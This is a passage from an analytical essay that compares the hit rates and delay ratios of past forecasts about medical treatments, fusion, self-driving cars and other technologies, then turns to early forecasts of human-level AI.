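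Some of the 32 later proved ineffective, or less effective than the famous article had reported. The median was 44 years for these and 17 for the others. Vitamin E and estrogens, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits from them. Seventeen years is therefore a better guide than 24 for a treatment that holds up.

The blog post *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) points out that requiring 1,000 citations tilts this sample toward treatments for common, high-profile diseases. The sample has no bone marrow transplants and none of the important antibody drugs for cancer. It also includes only treatments that somebody had declared effective, so it can't show how often promises come true.

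It does suggest that the 2003 count stopped a little early. If sound treatments often take more than 17 years, some of the 101 promises may have succeeded after 2002. There can't be many, because most of the promises had already passed the 10 to 12 years after which human testing became unlikely. The two studies also measured delays from different starting points, which is a common problem. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 studies of delays in medical research and found few that they could compare.

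### Newer medical samples

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) used a larger sample, drawn from 122 systematic reviews of how treatments had moved from animals to people. The reviews covered 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, half had reached some study in people, 40 percent a randomized trial and 5 percent approval.

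These treatments reached a randomized trial about one and a half times as often as the promises in the 2003 study, yet the same share won approval. Those that were approved got there quickly, a median of ten years after the first animal study. Approval rates varied a good deal by disease. Only about 1 percent of the 166 treatments for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, won approval, compared with 20 percent for cancer, though that was only three of 15 treatments.

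For *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press* (2020), Bailey and Balls searched British national newspapers from 1995 for animal research with a specific promise for human patients, and found 27 different "breakthroughs". By 2020 they counted one success (an injectable paste for mending broken bones), three partial successes, three inconclusive results and 20 failures.

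Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments, and some of the scoring is harsh. Galanthamine, a drug from daffodils, won approval for Alzheimer's disease in Britain and the United States, but it counts as only a partial success, partly because its developers had not needed the rat experiments in the news story. That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it is irrelevant to whether the promise came true.

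There was also progress soon afterward on three promises that Bailey and Balls had counted as failures. One failed because no drug that blocks the cancer gene *ras* had been approved, but American regulators approved a drug against one *ras* mutation in May 2021. Another failed because no human DNA vaccine had been approved, but India authorized one against COVID-19 that August. The third failed because nobody was transplanting animal organs into people, but in January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore gave a man a heart from a genetically modified pig, and he lived for two months. In 1995 a British transplant team had hoped to start human trials of pig hearts the following year, so its forecast has a delay ratio of about 20. Even if all three promises now count as partial successes, only seven of the 27 breakthroughs have succeeded even partly.

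Hackam's earlier study, which Bailey and Balls summarize, found a somewhat higher rate. He followed 76 highly cited animal studies from seven top journals. Of these, 28 had favorable results in human trials, and eight, or about 11 percent, led to approved treatments.

### Stem cells in the newspapers

In a 2015 study, Kalina Kamenova and Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta counted promises before anyone could know how they would turn out. According to EuroStemCell's *Ethics to Hype*, a summary that Caulfield reviewed, they collected 307 articles on stem cells and regenerative medicine that 14 British, American and Canadian newspapers published from 2010 to 2013. Of these, 212, or 69 percent, said that treatments would arrive within five to ten years or sooner.

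In 64 percent of the 212 articles, the date came from a scientist, either as a quotation or as information, although scientists often blame journalists for such dates. Some of these scientists may have felt pressure from reporters to name a date, as fusion researchers did.

The study has no hit rate (the share of promises that came true under the scorer's rule), but all its forecasts had come due by the end of 2023. A forecast that some new stem cell treatment would arrive within ten years was right. Europe approved Holoclar, which uses a patient's own stem cells to repair a burned cornea, in 2015. Japan conditionally approved a treatment for spinal cord injury in 2018, after a trial with 13 patients. American regulators approved Ryoncil, for children with a dangerous complication of bone marrow transplants, in December 2024.

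*Is belief larger than fact* (Bubela, Li and colleagues, 2012) compared 13,249 newspaper articles on stem cell therapies with 3,404 registered clinical trials. The newspapers wrote mostly about embryonic stem cells and about conditions such as Parkinson's disease, stroke and spinal cord injury. The trials mostly used adult blood-forming cells, which doctors had long been transplanting to treat blood cancers. Only 639 tested something new, and most of these were early trials. Just 69 concerned the brain or nerves, and only one of those used embryonic cells. Its sponsor, Geron, stopped after treating four people.

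By the end of 2025, neither American nor European regulators had approved a stem cell treatment for any of those three conditions, so the ten-year forecasts failed on that milestone. The trial registers in 2011 already gave good reason to doubt them. The stem cell researcher George Daley was more careful. He expected effective products in 10 to 15 years, or by about 2027, because new biotechnologies usually take about two decades. Elsewhere he said that it might take most of the century to use cells fully as medicines.

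### Forecasts about technology in general

Forecasts outside medicine have done much better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant a wrong prediction. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

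About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Averaging the ratings made the test fairly strict. If five judges rated a forecast 2 and three rated it 3, the average was about 2.4 and the forecast failed, although most of the panel thought it had come true.

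In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, worked out how confident the two forecasters had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. They must have put the main 100 higher still, so their result of 45 percent means they were very overconfident.

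Muehlhauser then commissioned a broader check, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Carie Mullins's team took forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, on subjects ranging from population to spaceflight. They found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could check 435 of them. A forecast with a single date counted as a hit if the actual wait was within 30 percent of the forecast wait, which means a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

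Under this rule, a forecast can miss by being too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Kennedy's Moon landing, with a ratio of 0.95, would be a hit. Simon's chess forecast would be a miss. Fauci's COVID-19 vaccine forecast would also be a miss, because the vaccine came in half the time he had allowed.

Of the 435 forecasts, 152 were hits, or 35 percent. The rate for technology was 47 of 128, or 37 percent. *The Year 2000* had 12 hits out of 32, or 38 percent, a little below Albright's figure. A 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, scored lowest among the larger documents. RAND had asked panels of experts for dates, and 11 of 61 were hits, or 18 percent. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did far better than expert opinion, with 38 hits out of 80, or 48 percent.

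Two conclusions in Mullins need care. The first is that all the methods beat a random guess, which would be right 21 percent of the time. But the statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and expert opinion was right only 17 percent of the time in the trimmed data. The second is that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. That comparison covers only the 236 forecasts whose event happened and had a date. It leaves out 187 whose event had not happened and 12 that came true more than 23 years late. Many of the 187 were presumably too optimistic, so the finding holds only for forecasts that came true reasonably soon.

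*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, also found early and late errors about equally common. Accuracy in that study depended on the forecasting method and on how far ahead the forecast looked. In the 2018 study the time span made no difference, with hit rates between 33 and 37 percent whether forecasters looked ten years ahead or more than 20.

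Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reached a more favorable verdict in 2018. They asked experts to check 1990s forecasts of the military technology of 2020, and judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. Because they published two years before 2020, a few of their verdicts may have changed.

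*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which has the oldest sample, compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and technical expertise helped little, if at all.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Sample | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 101 medical promises, 1979–1983 | a license by October 2002 | 5% |
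| The same 101 promises | extensive use by October 2002 | 1% |
| 281 treatments tested on animals | approval, at least ten years after the first animal study | 5% |
| 27 newspaper breakthroughs, 1995 | clear success by 2020 | 4% |
| 61 forecasts by RAND's experts, 1964 | the event came within 30% of the forecast wait | 18% |
| 128 technology forecasts, several sources | the event came within 30% of the forecast wait | 37% |
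| 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | eight judges on average thought it had come true | 45% |

Much of the gap comes from what counts as success. A medical promise succeeds only when a regulator accepts evidence that the treatment works, whereas a technology forecast may succeed as soon as the technology exists. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common by then did not.

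A review of drugs for acute injuries, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. It classified 83 drugs that had gone from studies in rodents to trials in people. Only three, or 4 percent, were new drugs that won approval for the injury in question. Another four had approval with caveats, and 29 had approval for some other condition. Counting all of these, the rate is 43 percent, close to Albright's figure for technology.

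The results also depend on who does the scoring. Albright's eight judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they agreed least on vaguely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Simon scored his own predictions at 75 percent, and Bailey and Balls had a reason to want a low score. The studies that rely on licenses and published trials leave the least room for opinion.

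Accuracy also varied by field. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why. One likely reason is that computer chips improved at a steady pace for decades, so forecasters could extend a trend. That advantage disappears when a forecast depends on a method nobody has found yet. Simon's forecast about computer chess, for example, took four times as long to come true as he said it would.

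In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) is skeptical about how much anyone can learn from such studies. He argues that old forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom come with a stated confidence, and that there is usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Some others were too easy, such as one scored by Mullins's team that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. Muehlhauser was also not convinced by the 21 percent figure for random guessing.

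His objections are strong when applied to small differences, such as the one between 37 and 45 percent, or to rankings of forecasting methods. They matter less for the medical studies, where the promises were specific and a regulator's approval is easy to check. No reasonable rescoring would raise the count from five licenses out of 101 to 45.

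## How often and how quickly the claims came true

Studies of many promises mostly count how many came true. They seldom measure how late the promises were, which matters just as much to anyone planning around one. The table shows how late 26 dated promises about eight technologies were, in order of delay ratio.

The table leaves out people who predicted a long wait, such as Wilbur Wright and Rodney Brooks, and the vaccine specialists who answered a survey. It also leaves out promises that depended on a budget that never came, such as the American fusion plan of 1976. It excludes forecasts of human-level AI because it is meant for comparison with them. Each score uses the milestone closest to the speaker's own words, or the more generous milestone if the words allow two.

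| Speaker and year | Milestone | Horizon, years | Reached | Delay ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Thrasher, 2015 | gene editing in the clinic | 25 | 2023 | 0.3 | closed, on time |
| Anderson, 1968 | first attempt at gene therapy | 5 | 1970 | 0.4 | closed, on time |
| Baltimore, 1978 | gene therapy tried in bone marrow | 5 | 1980 | 0.4 | closed, on time |
| Fauci, 2020 | COVID-19 vaccine | 1.5 | 2020 | 0.5 | closed, on time |
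| Helion, 2023 | fusion electricity for Microsoft | 5.6 | no | at least 0.6 | open, not yet due |
| Low, 1961 | Moon landing | 10.9 | 1969 | 0.8 | closed, on time |
| Brin, 2012 | self-driving cars commercially available, as taxis | 10 | 2020 | 0.8 | closed, on time |
| Kennedy, 1961 | Moon landing | 8.6 | 1969 | 0.95 | closed, on time |
| Cockcroft, early 1958 | practical fusion power | 50 | no | at least 1.4 | open |
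| Anderson, about 1998 | a gene therapy for virtually every disease | 20 | no | at least 1.4 | open |
| Brin, 2012 | the public can ride in a self-driving car | 5 | 2020 | 1.6 | closed, late |
| Heckler, 1984 | HIV vaccine ready for testing | 2 | 1987 | 1.7 | closed, late |
| Heckler, 1984 | HIV blood test widely available | 0.5 | 1985 | 1.7 | closed, late |
| Researcher in *Science News*, 1968 | fusion power | 30 | no | at least 1.9 | open |
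| Ford, 2016 | driverless taxis in volume | 5.4 | abandoned | at least 1.9 | open |
| General Motors, 2017 | driverless taxis in dense cities | 2.1 | 2022 | 2.2 | closed, late |
| Urmson, March 2015 | no need for a license in Silicon Valley | 4.5 | 2025 | 2.4 | closed, late |
| Clinton, 1997 | AIDS vaccine | 10 | no | at least 2.9 | open |
| Laser fusion program, 2004 | ignition of a fuel pellet | 6 | 2022 | 3.0 | closed, late |
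| Dostert, 1954 | machine translation in important fields | 5 | 1970 | 3.2 | closed, late |
| Bishop, late 1950s | full-scale fusion device | 20 | no | at least 3.4 | open |
| Bhabha, 1955 | fusion as a power supply | 20 | no | at least 3.5 | open |
| Simon, 1957 | computer chess champion | 10 | 1997 | 4.0 | closed, late |
| Musk, 2019 | a million robotaxis | 1.7 | no | at least 4.5 | open |
| Musk, 2015 | complete autonomy | 2 | no | at least 5.5 | open |
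| Thonemann and Cockcroft, September 1958 | fusion energy equals energy input | 10 | 2022 | 6.4 | closed, late |

The table treats Bhabha's forecast as a promise of electricity. Time's *The Atomic Future*, published the week of the conference, supports this reading. It reported that he predicted useful electric power by 1975 and insisted that this was conservative. None of the fusion power claims in the table has come true yet. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the European Union's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy, found that no machine yet combines high performance with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology that a power plant needs.

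Seven of the 26 promises came true on time, nine came true late, nine are overdue, and Helion's is not due until the end of 2028. The share on time is 27 percent, or 31 percent if Helion delivers on time. Dropping Helion from the count would be unfair, because a table that included recent promises only after they had succeeded would favor the optimists. Collins and Thrasher's forecast, for example, isn't due until 2040 and is in the table only because it came true early.

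The table can't include people who refused to give a date, even if they were right, as Cockcroft and Lewis Strauss were. *Harnessing H-Power*, a newspaper report from the 1955 Geneva conference, gives Cockcroft's view, two days after Bhabha's speech, that nobody could forecast when fusion power would arrive. Strauss, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that uranium would remain the standard reactor fuel for some time unless there was an unforeseen "breakthrough".

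It is hard to test whether a speaker's stake in a technology affects how often their promises come true, because nearly everyone in the table had a stake. People speaking for companies made eight of the promises. Seven of those have been decided, and only one came true on time, compared with six of 18 for the other speakers. But all seven decided company promises were about self-driving cars, so the difference may come from the technology.

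### Counting the promises that are still open

Among the 16 promises that have come true, the median delay ratio is 1.65. This underestimates the typical delay because it leaves out the ten promises that are still open. Counting those ten as if they came true today would also give too low a figure, since none of them has come true yet.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains it with ten imaginary patients. The first death leaves nine of ten alive, and the second leaves eight of nine. One patient then drops out of the study, so the third death leaves six of seven. Multiplying the three fractions gives about 0.69, the estimated chance of living past the third death.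 The patient who dropped out counts as a survivor until leaving and is not counted after that.

In general, the share still alive is the product, over every time at which somebody died, of

1 − *d* / *n*

where *d* is the number who died at that time and *n* is the number still under observation just before it. For promises, coming true takes the place of dying and the delay ratio takes the place of days. An open promise counts until its minimum ratio and then leaves the calculation.

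| Delay ratio | Promises still waiting just before | Came true | Share still unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26 | 1 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 25 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 1 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 16 | 1 | 68% |
| 1.7 | 15 | 2 | 59% |
| 2.2 | 11 | 1 | 54% |
| 2.4 | 10 | 1 | 48% |
| 3.0 | 8 | 1 | 42% |
| 3.2 | 7 | 1 | 36% |
| 4.0 | 4 | 1 | 27% |
| 6.4 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

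The row for 1.6 starts with 16 unfulfilled promises. There were 19 at 0.95, but one came true at that point and two open ones (Cockcroft's and Anderson's of 1998) dropped out of the count at 1.4. One of the 16 came true at 1.6, so the share still unfulfilled falls from 73 percent to 15/16 of that, or 68 percent.

The median delay ratio is 2.4, the point where the share first drops below half. By this estimate, 27 percent of claims come true within the claimed horizon, 41 percent within twice the horizon and 58 percent within three times. The last rows mean little, and the curve reaches zero at 6.4 only because the last remaining forecast, Thonemann and Cockcroft's, happened to come true.

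The estimates higher up are also imprecise. The standard error formula for such a curve gives a range of about 10 to 45 percent for the 27 percent estimate, and that range is too narrow if the promises depend on one another.

D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and the promises fit none of them well. The first is that dropping out is unrelated to the outcome. Ford's promise dropped out because Ford gave up, much as a patient might leave a study because the treatment is failing. However, counting it as a promise that will never come true leaves the median at 2.4.

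The method also assumes that early and late claims have the same prospects. This holds up fairly well, since four of the 13 claims made before 1990 came true on time, as did three of the 12 later ones that have been decided. It also needs exact dates, and several of these are guesses, such as reading Anderson's "few years" as five.

The curve also doesn't show whether an unfulfilled promise is late or will never come true. For example, it would look the same today whether Musk's million robotaxis were two years away or 200.

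### Counting each technology once

Fourteen of the 26 promises are about fusion or self-driving cars, and they are not independent pieces of evidence. The plasmas that leaked heat in the 1960s upset the forecasts of Bhabha, Bishop and Cockcroft, and the opening of Waymo's service in October 2020 settled both of Brin's forecasts. Adding ten more quotations about fusion to the table would make the evidence that promises fail look stronger, but it would only repeat the same evidence.

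A simple remedy is to keep only the earliest promise for each technology. Brin made two promises about self-driving cars on the same day, so it makes sense to keep the one with the shorter timeline.

| Technology | Promise kept | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | Anderson, 1968 | 0.4 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Fauci, 2020 | 0.5 |
| Moon landing | Low, 1961 | 0.8 |
| Self-driving cars | Brin, 2012 | 1.6 |
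| HIV vaccine | Heckler, 1984 | 1.7 |
| Machine translation | Dostert, 1954 | 3.2 |
| Fusion power | Bhabha, 1955 | at least 3.5 |
| Computer chess | Simon, 1957 | 4.0 |

Three of the eight (38 percent) came true on time, and the median delay ratio falls to about 1.7. Counting all 26 promises but weighting each technology equally gives nearly the same share on time, 36 percent.

The result depends heavily on the choice of each claim. In 1968 Anderson promised only that somebody would try gene therapy, and Stanfield Rogers's failed attempt fulfilled that promise. Replacing it with Anderson's promise from about 1998, which is overdue, lowers the share that came true on time from three in eight to two in eight. Even if the eight cases were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 76 percent.

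Selection bias affects these shares more than the arithmetic does. Most of the eight technologies were chosen because their promises are famous, and the Moon landing and the COVID-19 vaccine were chosen because they arrived on time. Deliberately adding two more successes would raise the share that arrived on time from 38 to 50 percent. The delays are probably more reliable than that share, but they also depend on which technologies were chosen.

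### The chance that the next promise comes true

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* is a better source for a base rate because it selected its 101 medical promises by a written rule. Five of them had led to a licensed treatment after about 20 years, so the obvious estimate of the next such promise's chance of doing the same is about 5 percent.

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If *S* of *T* past cases succeeded, the chance for the next one is

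(*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2)

Adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases gives an estimated success rate of (5 + 1) / (101 + 2), or about 6 percent, for the medical promises. This rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every success rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. It is most useful when there are few cases, because the plain share of successes can then be absurd. If none of the eight large HIV vaccine trials counts as a success, the plain share gives the next vaccine no chance, while the rule gives it 1/10. Counting the Thai trial as a success raises the rule's estimate to 2/10.

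The rule treats the new case as interchangeable with the past ones, so its estimate is only as good as the reference class. Later news should also change that estimate. Nineteen of the 101 promises had at least one favorable randomized trial. If those 19 included all five that led to licensed treatments, as they probably did, a promise with a favorable trial has a (5 + 1) / (19 + 2), or 29 percent, chance of leading to a licensed treatment. A promise that has gone 12 years without any published study in people has a much lower chance than the original 6 percent.

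### Waiting in proportion to the time already spent

Fusion power has no list of similar cases to count. All that a forecaster knows for certain is that people have been trying for about 70 years without success. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, turn this into a forecast. After *T* years without success, the chance of success within the next *t* years is

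*t* / (*T* + *t*)

For fusion, the formula gives a chance of 20/90, or about 22 percent, of success in the next 20 years. The chance reaches one half when *t* equals *T*, so a search that has lasted 70 years has an even chance of succeeding within another 70.

The formula fixes a flaw in the ordinary rule of succession, whose answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while a colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 48 percent. The formula uses the limit as the trials get ever shorter, which is 50 percent whatever unit of time they start with.

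With 70 years of data, the choice of time unit hardly changes the estimate. In yearly trials, the chance that fusion fails again next year is 71/72, the chance that it then fails the year after is 72/73, and so on up to 90/91. These 20 fractions multiply to 71/91, so the chance of success within 20 years is 20/91, also 22 percent. Counting in decades gives 20 percent.

| Milestone | Counting from | Years so far | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
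|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power plant | 1955, Bhabha's speech | about 70 | 13% | 22% |
| HIV vaccine | 1984, Heckler's announcement | 42 | 19% | 32% |
| Car that drives itself anywhere | 2009, Google's project | 17 | 37% | 54% |

The choice of starting date is partly subjective. Counting fusion from the large American budgets of the mid-1970s makes the search about 50 years old and raises the 20-year chance to 29 percent. The formula also gives every year equal weight, although the effort varies a great deal. Fusion for Energy counted about €20 billion in public and private money for fusion in China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2022 to 2025. If each of the next 20 years had twice the work of an average past year, they would count as 40 years, and the chance would be 40/110, or 36 percent.

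Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when a search has only just begun and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. It gives any one-year-old search a 67 percent chance of success within two more years, whether the goal is a vaccine or a time machine.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula in 1993 by a different route. He argued that an observer has no reason to think they are seeing something at a special time in its life, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. He applied this to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species.

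Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's argument doesn't support such forecasts. Half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but this applies to a thing whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast has to come from what one knows about how long such things last. Gott's formula gave each of six dogs older than ten an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any had reached that age.

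Caves concludes that the formula is reasonable only when nothing is known about the typical time scale. That rules out using it for a dog's lifespan or for a Moon landing with a schedule of test flights. Fusion may come close to meeting the condition. Turchi recalls that when the research programs were 10, 20 and 30 years old, the reactor was said to be that many years away, as though the time already spent were the only time scale. But fusion now has other time scales, such as how long it takes to build and test SPARC. Caves adds that current information about a particular case is usually worth more than any general formula, so a result from SPARC should change the 22 percent figure a good deal.

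### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

Some speakers count the missing breakthroughs instead of naming a date. To estimate a probability from such a count, suppose that a field produces one breakthrough every five years on average and that breakthroughs are equally likely to come at any time.

Cut the next *t* years into *n* short intervals. The average number of breakthroughs in the whole period is *μ* = *t*/5, so the chance of one in any single interval is *μ*/*n*. The chance that every interval is empty is

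(1 − *μ*/*n*)^*n*

which approaches e^(−*μ*) as the intervals get shorter. For exactly one breakthrough, there are *n* intervals where it could fall and the others must be empty, which gives *μ* e^(−*μ*) in the same way. The chance of exactly *k* is

*μ*^*k* e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. If the technology needs two breakthroughs, it fails to arrive in time when the period brings none or only one. The chance that it does arrive is therefore

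1 − e^(−*μ*) (1 + *μ*)

Over five years, *μ* is 1 and the chance is 1 − 2/e, or 26 percent. Over ten years, *μ* is 2 and the chance is 1 − 3e^(−2), or 59 percent.

Now suppose that two more breakthroughs turn out to be necessary, which nobody had foreseen. The technology needs four, so the period must not bring none, one, two or three:

1 − e^(−2) (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) = 0.14

The ten-year chance drops from 59 percent to 14.

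| Breakthroughs needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 58% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 35% | 57% |

Unforeseen breakthroughs matter more than the exact date or even a fairly large mistake about the pace of discovery. If a speaker counts two missing breakthroughs but four are needed, and they come every five years on average, the chance of getting all four within ten years is 14 percent. Extending the deadline to 15 years raises it only to 35 percent, which doesn't make up for the two that the speaker missed. If two are enough but breakthroughs come every ten years, the ten-year chance is still 26 percent. It is therefore worth asking how sure the speaker is of the count. If two and four are equally likely to be the right number, the ten-year chance at the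 five-year pace is about 37 percent.

If two breakthroughs are needed, the chance of having made them all reaches one half after 8.4 years. If four are needed, it takes 18.4 years. When someone foresees only half of the breakthroughs needed, the technology will therefore typically take about 2.2 times as long as they predicted. That is close to the median of 2.4 for the 26 promises, but the match may be a coincidence, because some of those promises, such as those about self-driving taxis, seem to have been late for other reasons.

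The five-year pace is only an illustration, and real breakthroughs don't arrive so evenly. Six of the discoveries behind the nuclear reactor came within about 16 months. At one every five years, the chance of that would be less than one in a million. The first breakthrough in machine translation came 36 years after Dostert's forecast, and most of the others came between 2014 and 2017. Fusion has had about four breakthroughs in 70 years, counting the tokamak, the H-mode, ignition and the new magnets. At that pace, two more would have only an 11 percent chance of arriving within ten years.

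### What a receding date shows

When a project has a real schedule, the wait gets a year shorter every year. Bhabha subtracted the time that had passed since his fusion forecast when he answered "Twenty minus two", but hardly anyone else did this. Half a century after his forecast, Chris Llewellyn-Smith, who chaired the council of ITER, expected "considerably more than thirty years" to pass before large-scale use of fusion power, according to Modern Power Systems. The same article describes a dinner late in the twentieth century at which a fusion researcher toasted the hope that his colleagues' children would live to see fusion power. Two others changed "children" to "grandchildren".

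If forecasts put a technology 20 or 30 years away for half a century, it wasn't on a fixed schedule, but that doesn't prove that the technology is impossible or even that the forecasters were unreasonable. For comparison, an atom of cesium-137 has an even chance of decaying within the next 30 years, and if it hasn't decayed by then, it has an even chance of decaying within the 30 years after that. The expected wait stays the same however long the atom has already lasted.

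If an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the expected wait is 1/*p* years, however many years have passed without it. If fusion had a constant chance of one in 30 each year, "30 years away" would have been the right estimate in 1955, in 1990 and today.

The long wait does count against the more optimistic versions. The chance of 71 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^71

| Expected wait | Yearly chance | Chance of no success in 71 years |
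|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 3% |
| 30 years | 3.3% | 9% |
| 50 years | 2% | 24% |
| 100 years | 1% | 49% |

After so long, a constant expected wait of 20 years is hard to believe, but one of 50 years fits the record well enough. A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of success at first should lower their estimate of it with each year of failure. The expected wait then grows with the time already spent, which is the pattern Turchi remembers.

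Mathematical conjectures provide a larger sample of waiting times. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. They could not reject the simplest model, in which an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 1 percent a year of being settled, for an average wait of about 100 years. They did the study in response to a magazine forecast, based on only 18 solved problems, that gave the P versus NP problem about an even chance of being solved by 2024. Leaving out open problems makes waits look shorter than they are, as does leaving out unfulfilled promises.

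Hisano and Sornette's own estimate for the same question was 41 percent. They seem to have counted from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, because a 1 percent chance each year gives 41 percent over 53 years. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and if the yearly chance is constant, the earlier years don't make a later solution more likely. The 12 years to 2024 therefore give only about 11 percent. No solution had appeared by the end of 2024, which is consistent with either figure.

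Hisano and Sornette are cautious about their model. The number of mathematicians has grown, so the chance per year may have changed, and their list probably lacks many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few decades. The model also describes a time when only people proved theorems, so it is a poor guide now that AI systems do too.

The comparison with the atom does not excuse people who named dates. Physicists don't predict that a particular atom will decay in 2010 and then, when it doesn't, in 2040. Someone who believes the chance is constant should state it, for example as 3 percent a year. Bhabha and Bishop did not, so their promises still count as overdue.

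A constant chance also fits fusion badly because an atom shows no progress before it decays. Fusion experiments improved enormously while the expected date moved later. The breakthrough model suggests how both can happen. If a field needs two breakthroughs and gets one every five years, the expected wait is ten years. If each breakthrough also reveals a new obstacle that takes another breakthrough to overcome, the field always needs two, and the expected wait stays at ten years however many breakthroughs researchers make. Fusion has worked something like this, with each advance exposing a new problem.

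Fusion researchers usually blame underfunding, which would have the same effect. If a reactor needs 30 years of well-funded work and the funding never comes, it will stay 30 years away.

The pattern can change over time. Takeda and colleagues fitted a curve to the wait for a demonstration fusion plant. The wait grew at first, almost as fast as in Turchi's description, then stayed nearly level, as it would with a constant chance, and finally shrank on schedule. The data include jokes, so this is only weak evidence that fusion now has a real schedule.

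A better check is to compare the lists of unsolved problems from two dates. If the list gets shorter while the predicted date moves later, the delay is more likely due to slow funding or slow work. If old problems remain and new ones are added, the predicted date will probably move later again. Radiation damage to the reactor's materials, which Teller warned about in 1958, was still on Holdren's list in 2024.

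## Past claims about human-level AI

AI researchers began forecasting human-level machines in the late 1950s, and their predicted dates slipped much as those for fusion power did. In the past decade, though, forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too slow, some by a factor of five or more.

### Good, McCarthy and the early optimists

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, made four different forecasts in 11 years, and Muehlhauser found the original wording of each. At first Good wrote about a "really useful artificial brain". By 1965 he was forecasting an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

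| Year of forecast | Good's date | Far end | Delay ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 1979 (20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½) | 1989 | at least 2.2 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 1978 | at least 4.0 |
| 1965 | "more probable than not" before 2001 | 2000 | at least 1.7 |
| 1970 | about 1994, give or take 10 years | 2004 | at least 1.6 |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's predicted date moved 16 years later. The ratios for 1965 and 1970 are lower than the one for 1962 mainly because he allowed more time.

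In 1962 he argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on creatures in human form. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. AI developed in a different order, and computers beat the world chess champion well before robots could cross rough ground.

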